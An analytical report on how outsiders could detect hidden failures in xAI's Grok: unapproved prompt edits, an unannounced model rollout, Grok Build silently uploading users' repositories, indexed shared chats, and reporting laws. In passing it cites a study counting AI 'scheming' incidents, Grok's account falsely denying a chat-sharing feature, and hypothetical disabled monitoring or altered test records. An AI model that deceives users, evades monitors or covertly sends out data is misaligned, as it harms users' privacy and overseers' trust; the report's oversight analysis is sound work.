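API testers do not fully control the prompt either. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok in the Convovo study included about 1,240 extra tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads, which the researchers could neither see nor remove. That would be around 900 words of ordinary English. If xAI was already adding such text in summer 2025, the version the Times tested without the public bot's prompt was not entirely free of instructions. Testers can still record the length of the hidden text every day. A jump from 1,240 to 1,300 tokens would suggest that xAI had edited something, though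 this check would miss an edit that kept the length the same.

Web search also makes it harder to compare results from different dates. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that when Parikh turned off search for 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Its recommendations evidently depended on what it found online, so new articles could change them even if xAI changed nothing. Testing with search off would remove that influence, but it would also have hidden the February rule about sources.

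A tester could partly solve this by asking the live bot and a fixed API version the same questions at the same time, with search on for both. If the answers from both change, new search results are a likely cause. If only the bot's answers change, its prompt, code or model is more likely to be the cause. The comparison is imperfect because the bot and the API may search differently, and xAI can change its search tool for both.

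The tests would also have to be frequent. If the May edit was live for ten hours, a test at a random time each day would have had about a 42% chance of falling within that period, and a weekly test about 6%. But frequent tests of Grok would often detect legitimate updates, such as the run of prompt edits in July 2025. While the prompt repository was current, a tester could have checked each detected change against it and investigated those with no matching edit. The repository is now out of date, so almost no detected change would have a match.

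Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy ran into a related difficulty with ChatGPT around the 2026 US midterm elections. Volunteers asked political questions in their own accounts, which is closer to ordinary use than an API test. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) describes the second round, with 167 volunteers in November. Each volunteer asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could see how much answers differed under the same settings.

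Before the election, 78% of the answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information that OpenAI had integrated into ChatGPT, and afterwards none did. Random variation can't explain a drop that large. But the researchers had also changed the questions to the past tense, asking whom a person "should have voted for". OpenAI may have switched the source off once voting ended, or ChatGPT may have stopped consulting it because the question no longer concerned a coming election. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

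A successful test of Grok would have the same limitation. A very small p-value can show that the answers changed between two dates, and a good control can show that the prompt or the code is the likely reason. Neither can show who made the change or whether anyone reviewed it.

### Saved replies from 2025

Anyone who starts testing Grok after a change has no earlier answers of their own to compare against. But the @grok bot replies in public, and two research teams collected its replies during 2025 for other purposes. Their data could serve as a baseline.

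Bobek and colleagues randomly sampled Grok's replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, a period that includes the May episode. The sample contains 169,137 pairs of a user's prompt and Grok's reply, or about 2,000 a day. If one reply in a hundred on 14 May turned to South Africa, that day's sample would contain about 20 of them. Outsiders could use such a sample to estimate how many replies the edit affected.

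The researchers also had an AI model label the topics of prompts and replies. In most cases the two should match. On 14 May there should be more mismatches like the one where a question about the Baltimore Orioles player got a reply about crime and politics. The labels have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.76 against human judgments, but a jump in mismatches would still be visible as long as labeling errors were no more common on 14 May than on the days before it.

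The sample's main weakness is that Bobek and colleagues left out pairs when they could not retrieve the prompt or the reply, for example because someone had deleted it. The sample therefore probably contains too few of the South Africa replies, and an estimate from it would be a minimum.

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) describes the other collection, which is larger and runs from March to early October 2025, so it also covers the July failure. It contains 1,098,394 posts in 182,707 threads. To respect users' privacy and X's terms, the team released the posts' identification numbers and annotations but not their text. Anyone who wants to read the posts has to download them again from X, which returns nothing for posts that no longer exist.

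Those gaps could be informative. If the list includes a Grok reply that X no longer returns, the reply existed when the team collected it and has since disappeared. Counting the missing replies by date would show whether they cluster around 14 May and 8 July. The count would leave out replies that disappeared before the team could collect them, and it would not show who deleted the rest.

Researchers who still have the original text could make such an archive more useful by publishing a hash of each Grok reply next to its number. Someone with a screenshot of a deleted reply could then type out the words, compute the hash and check whether Grok had posted them.

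## Failures that would not show in replies, and how many there might be

Tests and archives of Grok's replies can reveal a failure only if it changes the replies. In July 2026 a researcher found that xAI's coding assistant was copying developers' entire projects to xAI's storage, though its answers showed no sign of it. The number of failures that have gone unnoticed depends mostly on their kind, since thousands of readers would see some kinds within hours but never see others.

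### What outsiders could see of a failure

A change is easiest to notice when it affects a large share of replies on every subject, as the May 2025 edit did. A change confined to a rare topic reaches few readers, and most of them don't know what Grok would have said a week earlier. The February 2025 rule was also narrow, but it affected a question many people were already asking.

Changes to sources or ranking are even harder to notice, because they leave the answers plausible. If someone at xAI moved one newspaper to the bottom of Grok's search results, Grok would still cite real sources, and every sentence it wrote might be true. Search rankings often shift for ordinary reasons, so even a reader who noticed the newspaper's absence would have little reason to suspect that someone had interfered. When Grok stopped naming Musk as a top spreader of misinformation in April 2025, The Decoder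 had earlier answers to compare but could not establish what had caused the change.

Some failures do not affect the model's replies. A company can collect more data than it admits, or let staff read users' private chats. Someone can switch off the monitoring meant to catch bad answers, and the answers will stay the same until something else goes wrong. Someone can also alter the record of a safety test, which makes the company's description of the model false without changing the model. There is no public evidence that anyone at xAI has disabled monitoring or altered test results. If either had happened, the public would most likely hear about it from an insider, like the former employees who have made allegations about the company's safety work.

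The cases below show how long the facts took to come out and who found them. None of the cases is known to involve unauthorized changes.

### A new model that xAI did not announce

Between 1 and 14 November 2025, xAI sent a growing share of users' questions on its website, X and its phone apps to early versions of a new model. It disclosed this on 17 November in *Grok 4.1* (2025), which calls it a "silent rollout". xAI had authorized the change, and companies often try out models this way, so the case tests only whether outsiders notice such a change.

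During those two weeks, xAI ran a blind comparison of the old and new models on live traffic, and the judges preferred the new one 64.78% of the time. If the models had been indistinguishable, each would have been preferred about half the time. The judges saw both answers and still preferred the old model in more than a third of cases. An ordinary user sees only one answer, which makes a change of model harder to notice.

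The models did differ in style. In one of the examples xAI published, a user writes that they miss their cat. The old model's reply contains condolences and a request for a favourite memory, while the new model's mentions "random meows" and the quiet spots where the cat used to sleep. The two replies are easy to tell apart side by side, but someone who received only one would have had no reason to wonder which model wrote it.

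Some users probably sensed a new tone in early November, but they could not have confirmed that xAI had swapped the model. A few days after the full release, people began sharing Grok's extravagant praise of Musk. If the early versions already praised him this way, up to two weeks passed without a similar outcry. But the final model may have differed from the early ones, and xAI also updated its published prompts on 18 November, so the praise may have had another cause.

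### Data that left users' computers

Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, runs on the developer's own computer and sends text to Grok. cereblab (2026) reported in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* that the assistant also uploaded whole repositories, meaning every tracked file in a project and the saved history of changes. cereblab is the online name of an independent researcher, who published the analysis on 11 July 2026, according to The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*.

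The researcher routed the tool's internet traffic through a program that recorded and decrypted each request. They put a file containing a unique marker into a real project and told Grok to reply "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build uploaded the project anyway. cereblab rebuilt it from the intercepted data and found the marker, then got the same result with a second, unrelated project. A user who saw only the "OK" reply would have had no reason to suspect the upload.

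In another test, the project consisted of 12 gigabytes of random files that the model never read. The channel that carried the conversation with Grok moved 192 kilobytes, while the storage channel moved about 27,800 times as much and was still uploading when the researcher stopped recording. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, because it only controlled whether xAI could train on the data.

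Even this researcher's early draft wrongly concluded that the large uploads were failing, because a network monitor had shown less than a megabyte being sent. The monitor was tracking one process while a separate one did the uploading.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the same version of the program stopped uploading on 13 July, and that six new tests found no storage requests. xAI had changed a setting on its servers, so users did not have to install anything. A later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could turn uploading back on in the same way. Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*, quotes the company as saying that it had stopped keeping Grok Build users' data by default on 12 July and was deleting what it had kept.

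cereblab could find the uploads because the data passed through a computer that the researcher controlled. Once it reached xAI's storage, nobody outside could follow it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) lists what remained unclear, including how many users were affected, how long xAI had kept the data, whether anyone had looked at it and how customers could verify its deletion. cereblab was careful to add that the tests did not show xAI training on the code.

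It is also unclear whether anyone broke a rule. In *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had seen no official explanation for the uploads. Gergely guessed that a few engineers had wanted to make debugging easier. The program contained a component named "xai-data-collector", so somebody had built the feature on purpose, but the name doesn't show who approved it or whether they understood how much it would collect.

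### Shared chats that anyone could search

Anyone who searched Google could see an earlier problem with users' data, but it took months to become widely known. When a Grok user pressed "share" on a conversation, xAI created a web page for it that search engines could list. *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) reported on 20 August 2025 that Google had, by its own estimate, indexed more than 370,000 of these pages. Some contained medical questions and personal details, and at least one contained a password.

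X users had been warning about this since January, about seven months before the Forbes article. In the meantime, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had used the feature to share a summary with his team. He learned from Forbes that the conversation was on Google. If an AI researcher didn't realize what the button did, most users probably didn't either.

After OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT feature that let chats appear in search results, Grok's public account falsely claimed that Grok had no such feature, and Musk replied "Grok ftw" ("for the win"). Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, notes that ChatGPT users had to opt in and saw a warning about this, while Grok users saw no such disclaimer. Google had indexed over 4,500 ChatGPT conversations and roughly 80 times as many from Grok.

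A Google spokesperson told Forbes that website owners have full control over whether search engines list their pages. xAI could therefore have kept the pages out of search results, but nobody has shown whether it left them open deliberately or by oversight. Testing Grok's answers would not have revealed the problem.

### Bugs that took Anthropic weeks to trace

Failures that do affect replies can be hard to trace, even for staff who have the logs. In August 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

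From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unexpectedly made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Once a user's message had gone to the wrong server, their later messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other.

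A misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September. A fault in how the system chose the next word was harder to track down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4 and removed the faulty code there only as a precaution.

Anthropic fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after it began. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug began, *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, announced that engineers had identified the root causes of all the reported problems.

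Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the company's tests did not show the decline, and the first complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations. Those rules help prevent staff from reading private chats, which would also be a hidden failure, but they made the decline harder to diagnose.

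A prompt change in April 2026 is closer to the Grok cases. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt on 16 April to keep answers short, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. During a later investigation, engineers ran ablations with a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

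No single user could have measured that drop. A tester would need to run about 3,000 tasks under each prompt to have a good chance of detecting a fall in a model's success rate from 80% to 77%. Users probably noticed the combined effect of this line and two other changes that spring. One of those changes was a bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning, and it had passed several human and automated code reviews.

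Anthropic can describe only the failures it found, so these accounts don't show how many it missed. But they suggest that xAI's staff could also have overlooked subtle changes to Grok, so some failures may be unknown even to the company.

### The chance that anyone notices

The chance that someone outside notices a failure depends on the number of replies the system gives while the failure lasts (*V*), the share of them it affects (*a*), and the chance that a reader recognizes an affected reply as wrong and reports it (*r*). Each reply then leads to a report with probability *a* × *r*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *ar*)ⱽ, which is very close to exp(−*V* × *a* × *r*) when *ar* is small. The detection probability is therefore:

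P = 1 − exp(−V × a × r)

The expected number of reports is *V* × *a* × *r*. The table uses 50,000 replies, about two hours of the @grok bot's output at the rate estimated earlier for August 2025. All the inputs are illustrative, because nobody outside xAI has measured *a* or *r* for a real failure.

| Illustrative failure | *a* | *r* | Expected reports | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bizarre text in one reply in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 50 | Over 99.9% |
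| Bizarre text on a rare topic | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Plausible but slanted answers on a rare topic | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 5% |
| One source missing from many plausible answers | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Data copied to the wrong place | 0 | Not applicable | 0 | 0% |

The missing source affects 100 times as many replies as the slanted answers on a rare topic, but readers are 100 times less likely to recognize it, so it is no more likely to be discovered. The number of people a failure reaches is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone will find it.

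The chance of discovery also depends heavily on how long a fault lasts. At the same rate of replies, the slanted answers would have about a 47% chance of being discovered if they lasted a full day and almost 99% if they lasted a week. Readers will probably discover a rare fault that they can recognize if nobody fixes it first, but probably not if it lasts only an afternoon.

The model assumes that reports are independent, which they aren't. Anthropic's routing error hit some users repeatedly, so ten bad answers might have produced one annoyed customer instead of ten. Reports multiply when a screenshot spreads on X and thousands of people start looking for the same fault. A public reply from @grok can have many readers, while an answer in the Grok app usually has only one, so *r* should be lower in the app.

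A single report may not be enough either. With three expected reports, the chance of at least one is 95%, but if journalists or engineers take a complaint seriously only after five people have made it, the chance of reaching that number is about 18%. For example, people had reported the problem with shared chats months before Forbes wrote about it.

Researchers can raise *r* by searching for reports that nobody has followed up. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analysed more than 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations that users had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It identified 698 incidents of "scheming", which it defines as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend, or related behaviour. This count is not a failure rate, because the study selected posts by keyword and could find only what users had chosen to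 share.

More reports can mean more failures or simply more people paying attention. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. They suggest that attention alone doesn't explain the increase, although users may also have become better at recognizing such behaviour. The same problem would affect any attempt to judge from complaints whether xAI's failures were becoming more common.

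### From two known cases to a total

If every failure is equally likely to be detected, we can estimate the total by dividing the number of known failures by the probability of detection. Two known unauthorized changes would imply about 4 in total if that probability is 0.5, and about 40 if it is 0.05. We can't tell from the known cases which probability is closer to the truth.

Two cases are also too few for a precise estimate. If each change had a 0.5 probability of being found, finding exactly two would be compatible with any total from 2 to 11, by the usual 95% standard. With a probability of 0.05, the range is 6 to about 140. If a colleague did approve the February rule, there may be only one known unauthorized change, and both central estimates would halve.

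The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that every failure has the same chance of discovery. Suppose a company had 2 glaring failures, each with a 95% chance of discovery, and 40 subtle ones, each with a 1% chance. Outsiders would expect to learn of about 2.3 of the 42, mostly the glaring ones. Someone who estimated the chance of discovery from those cases would conclude that almost nothing was hidden.

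The calculation cannot estimate the number of failures that outsiders have no chance of detecting, because they would find none whether there had been none or a hundred. The February and May changes therefore cannot be used to estimate how often xAI's staff might have read users' chats or edited a test record, and they are not evidence that anyone did. That estimate would require another source, such as access logs or an audit.

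### Why two lists don't help here

Biologists have a way to estimate a hidden total without knowing the detection probability. Suppose one of them nets 100 fish in a pond, marks them and puts them back. A week later she nets 80 fish and finds marks on 20. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the pond's population, which makes the total about 400. This method is called capture-recapture, and its formula is:

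N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of fish in both. For AI failures, the catches would be two lists of incidents. If users' complaints had revealed 6 failures at a company and a separate audit had found 8, with 3 on both lists, the estimate would be 16.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't make a failure more likely to be on the other. It also requires that every failure have a fair chance of appearing on each list, and that the set of failures stay the same between the two searches.

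The February and May changes don't meet these conditions. Both belong to a single list of incidents that users spotted in replies and the press then reported. Public incident databases can't be assumed to provide a second list, because they often draw heavily or exclusively on news reports, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out. Later cases follow the same pattern. For example, OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, is dated 13 July, two days after cereblab's analysis appeared.

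If someone nevertheless treated users' posts as one list and press reports as the other, both would contain the same two incidents. The formula would give 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, implying no hidden failures, but only because reporters read X. Numbers this small also make the estimate unstable. If only one incident were on both lists, the estimate would double to 4, and if neither were, the formula would require dividing by zero.

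The February discovery probably made users and reporters quicker to suspect the prompt in May. They already knew that someone at xAI could change Grok's instructions in ways the company would disown, and that Grok might reveal those instructions if asked.

An auditor with access to xAI's records could compile an independent list by comparing every edit to the live prompt with its approval. But if those records were complete, the auditor could count the unapproved edits directly and would not need an estimate.

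### What hospitals miss

Hospitals are a rare case where the share of failures that go unreported has been measured. In 2012, HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the US health department, estimated that hospitals' own incident-reporting systems had captured only 14% of cases of patient harm. According to hospital administrators, staff had not considered another 61% reportable. The remaining 25% were kinds of events that staff usually reported but in these cases did not.

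The 14% figure depends on a separate count of the harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) reports that an earlier study by the inspector general found that 13.5% of Medicare patients suffered an adverse event in hospital. The office could then check which of those events had been reported. According to Fierce Healthcare, the review covered 189 hospitals and patients discharged in October 2008.

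If the 14% detection rate applied to Grok, the two known changes would imply about 14 in total. There is little reason to trust that number, because nobody has independently counted xAI's failures. Nurses and doctors are also better placed to report failures than Grok's users. They are at the scene, have medical training and know there is a system for reporting harm, while users see only the reply. But a bad prompt can affect thousands of replies, whereas one injury affects one patient, and many people on X enjoy catching Grok in a mistake. The true detection rate for prompt changes could be well above or below 14%.

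The reasons staff did not report harm may apply to Grok better than the percentage does. About 70% of the unreported harm went unreported because staff, who were trained and looking directly at the patient, did not think it was the kind of thing to report. Readers of a plausible chatbot answer seem even less likely to recognize that something has gone wrong, so a low *r* for Grok is probably due more to people not recognizing failures than to people not bothering to complain.

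### Whether a change that matters must show in the end

Grok's whole purpose is to reply, so one could argue that any change that matters must eventually show in its replies. This is largely right for lasting changes to answers on familiar subjects. Users noticed the decline in Claude before Anthropic's tests detected it, and users found the February rule within about a week of Grok 3's release. Even a fault in one reply in a thousand would probably reach someone who recognized it eventually.

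But eventual discovery may come too late. The May edit was gone within about a day, and an equally brief change to a rare topic could easily have gone unnoticed. Voters who read a slanted answer the day before an election could not take back their votes if someone discovered the slant a week later.

A change can also matter in total without giving any one reader a reason to complain. If Grok's fact checks consistently left out one reliable source, perhaps no reader would be greatly misled, but over millions of replies the omission could change what many people believed. No single reply would reveal the omission, even though it was there from the start.

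The objection fails when the harm happens outside the replies. Grok Build could have answered every coding question correctly for years while uploading private projects. A developer whose password was in one of those projects was at risk as soon as the project was uploaded, and Axios noted that deleting the data later would not remove that risk. The Stack reported that two users checked the logs on their computers and found what they believed were uploads of their private repositories. Grok's replies to them contained no evidence of this.

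Disabled monitoring would affect users only by making some other failure last longer. Outsiders would see a slow response and could reasonably blame a small team or a bad night. An altered test record might have no visible effect. An outside tester might get a worse score than the company had published, but differences between the two tests could explain the gap as easily as a false record could.

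## Evidence from the law: reporting duties, securities filings and lawsuits

When a failure leaves no trace in a model's output, outsiders may still learn of it because a law requires the company to report it or because an employee comes forward. No law in force in early 2025 required xAI to report the February and May changes, and the laws that have taken effect since then probably wouldn't either. One former engineer has described xAI's safety work in a lawsuit against the company. His complaint covers the July failure but doesn't mention the two earlier changes.

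### Who must report what, and to whom

Two American state laws and two European Union laws come closest to covering changes like these.

| Law | Applies from | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", which requires death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | No, apart from an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
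| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Not routinely; the office reports once a year |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | A "serious incident", such as a death or a breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office | No |
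| EU Digital Services Act | Late August 2023 for X | No general duty to report incidents; X must assess its risks | Yearly, and before launching high-risk features | The Commission and the Irish regulator | Yes, but months later and with redactions |

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and outside researchers estimate that Grok 3 used more than that. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The third is loss of control of a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a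 way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The February rule would have met none of these tests. It changed a prompt, not the model's weights, and injured nobody. xAI called the May edit unauthorized, but SB 53 uses that word only about the weights. Whoever made the edit circumvented the company's code review, but the law covers deception by a model, not by a person.

New York's legislature first passed a broader definition in June 2025, under which an incident could also be a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including "controls limiting the ability to modify a frontier model". The May edit got past a control of roughly that kind, if a prompt counts as part of the model. Even so, xAI would have had to report the edit only if it was demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1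 billion in damage. The company could have argued that a line about South Africa was not such evidence. A regulator could have answered that someone able to add that line could also have deleted an instruction against helping with weapons. Neither argument will be tested, because the legislature replaced this definition in 2026 with one close to California's.

The EU AI Act's reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models began in August 2025, after both changes. It would be the most likely of the four to catch a similar change now, because one of its triggers does not require physical harm. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations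 that protect fundamental rights.

It is hard to name an obligation of that last kind that xAI broke in February by telling Grok to ignore some sources. The May edit is a better candidate because Grok spread a racial conspiracy theory in public. But a regulator would still have to identify the specific obligation, and a false claim about South Africa is not in itself incitement to hatred. The July replies, in which Grok recommended a second Holocaust, would be a much stronger case.

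xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, at the end of July 2025. That is the chapter with the deadlines. Signatories agree to report a disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10 and a breach of fundamental-rights obligations within 15. The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

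The Digital Services Act already applied to X in 2025. It requires platforms to alert the police or courts when they suspect a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety of a person", but neither change involved such a threat. It also requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, including effects on civic discourse, every year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Opening the @grok bot to X users in March 2025 might count as such a launch, but a one-sentence edit to the bot's prompt probably doesn't. The February change is even less likely to be covered, because it affected answers in the Grok assistant, most of which were never posted on X.

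The Commission could still have asked, because the Act lets it demand access to a large platform's "databases and algorithms" and an explanation of them. In January 2026, during the outcry over sexualized images made with Grok, it ordered X to keep all its internal documents about the chatbot until the end of the year. It then opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks before deploying Grok's features. Any records of the 2025 edits that X held in January 2026 should therefore have survived at least until the end of that year. But the order applied to X, and the prompt's version history may be in xAI's systems.

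### An unnoticed change that kills someone

Suppose an engineer, without approval, adds a line to the Grok app's prompt telling Grok not to warn people about drinking alcohol with a certain painkiller. The answers still read well, and no user complains. One user who would have heeded the warning drinks while taking the painkiller and dies.

xAI would have nothing to report under SB 53. Nobody touched the weights, the company had not lost control of the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. If the engineer had instead retrained the model to leave out the warning, the same death would follow from an unauthorized modification of the weights, and xAI would have 15 days from discovery to report it. So the duty would depend on which file the engineer changed, although the user would have read the same answer.

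Under the EU AI Act, a death is enough to trigger the reporting duty, whether the cause was the prompt or the weights. But a doctor would record a drug interaction and have no reason to look at the patient's phone. Unless someone connected the death with Grok, xAI would never become aware of its model's involvement, and the 10-day reporting period would never start.

A colleague might find the unapproved line a month later. xAI would then know about the edit but not the death. It would still have nothing to report unless it searched users' chats for people who had asked about the painkiller, and it might have good privacy reasons not to do that.

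Both laws push companies to look for incidents. California makes large developers describe how they identify critical safety incidents. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to keep track of serious incidents, and its code suggests following media reports and making it easy for users to complain. These methods mostly find failures that somebody has already noticed. If the painkiller line had harmed no one, neither law would require a report, however long the line stayed in the prompt.

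### Trivial edits and near misses

Legislators had reasons to set the thresholds high. xAI edited its published prompts at least five times in ten days in July 2025. If ten companies each made five edits a week and had to report every one, a regulator would receive 2,600 reports a year, most of them about wording. Staff could easily miss a dangerous change among them. Companies might also stop recording problems if they had to send every record to the government.

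Review of political prompts by a US state office would also raise a free-speech problem. An office that reviewed changes to a chatbot's instructions about Musk or South Africa would be examining something much like a newspaper's editorial policy. Companies would challenge that, and they might well win. A reporting duty tied to deaths and injuries avoids this problem.

Aviation shows why near misses should be recorded. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting such events, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually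 avoid a penalty.

xAI had a near miss of its own in February, when the harm was slight, and three months later someone got another line past review. The comparison is imperfect, because United's warning never reached the people who needed it, while xAI already knew about February. A report to a regulator would have helped only if somebody had then checked whether xAI had fixed its review process.

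US stock exchanges have a rule that addresses the volume problem. They must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) at once about a significant system failure or intrusion, but they can list those with little or no effect in a quarterly report. An equivalent for chatbots might require companies to log every edit to a live prompt together with its approval, promptly report any unapproved edit that reached the public, and let an auditor sample the rest. Under such a rule, xAI would have had to report the May edit, and the February one too if it is true that nobody reviewed it. The rule would not have required xAI to report the July update if someone had approved it in the normal way, so it would need a separate trigger for seriously harmful output.

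A law of this kind would also have a loophole, because each company's own rules determine which edits are unauthorized. A company that lets any engineer change the live prompt can't have an unauthorized change. The law would have to require a second person to approve edits first, or it would reward the companies with the weakest review.

### Promises that California can now enforce

California's SB 53 gives legal force to some promises that companies used to make voluntarily. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework is therefore a firmer commitment than its May 2025 statement. But the framework makes post-mortems optional, so xAI can skip one without breaking the law.

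The framework's access rules for insiders are stricter, but they mostly protect weights and personal data. The law doesn't require xAI to add a rule to the framework that every edit to a live prompt needs a second approval. If xAI did add one, an edit like the one in May could put the company in violation of its own framework even if it hurt nobody.

xAI said in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 that employees could anonymously report failures to follow the framework and would be safe from retaliation. SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law protects staff from retaliation only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and they reasonably believe that the company has violated the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger.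 An engineer who happened to notice an unreviewed political edit would probably meet neither condition and would have to rely on older, more general whistleblower law.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

SpaceX had to describe xAI's risks when it prepared to sell shares to the public in June 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, lists "bias, discrimination, toxicity, sycophancy, AI deception" among the problems the company might face. The list appears in the passages on AI regulation, a few pages after the risk factors begin on page 27. Those passages also name the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws as possible sources of cost and delay.

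SpaceX's most specific warning to investors about what Grok writes is that modes meant to be less restrained, such as the "Unhinged" voice mode, carry a higher risk of misinformation and of harassing or discriminatory content. The trouble in all three 2025 episodes was in Grok's ordinary replies, but an investor reading this warning might conclude that offensive output comes from features users choose to turn on.

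SpaceX is more forthcoming about images. It discloses investigations and class actions over sexualized pictures, an Irish privacy inquiry opened in February 2026, and past loss of access to some markets. A draft that Reuters saw in April already contained a similar warning. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026), notes that companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so a warning doesn't mean that the company expects the outcome.

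In a passage on computer security, SpaceX names insiders, along with foreign governments and criminals, as people who might cause an incident, and it includes "process, coding or human errors" among the causes. It adds that incidents have disrupted its products before and that it can't be sure its controls will detect or contain the next one. The February and May edits would fit this description. But the consequences SpaceX lists are stolen or leaked data, damaged systems and interrupted service, and an investor would not learn from the passage that an employee could change what Grok tells the public about politics.

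SpaceX mentions neither the February and May changes nor the July replies in its risk factors on AI regulation, staffing, lawsuits or computer security. Omitting them was probably lawful. Under a Supreme Court test from 1976, a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". Two prompt edits that together lasted perhaps a few days, a year before the share sale, would hardly have affected the price of a company seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion. US law also requires listed companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting, but those controls would not cover Grok's prompt.

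Vague warnings can still expose a company to lawsuits. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for warning that privacy failures could happen but not disclosing one it had already found. SpaceX reduced that risk by writing that incidents "have in the past" occurred, but readers can't tell which incidents it means.

*SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the pension-fund adviser SOC Investment Group complained to the SEC about a different omission, saying that SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March 2026, or that Musk had said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". In its 1 June filing, SpaceX had written only that "continued turnover may impact employee morale" and make it harder to expand the AI business. SOC owns no SpaceX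 shares and had criticized the company's governance before. The departures also matter here because people who leave take with them their knowledge of who could edit the prompt in 2025.

### Devin Kim's complaint

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked at xAI from April 2024 to September 2025, sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's shares began trading. His law firm, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed the *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in Santa Clara County. The complaint presents only Kim's side and was written to win a case, and everything in it about xAI's conduct is an allegation.

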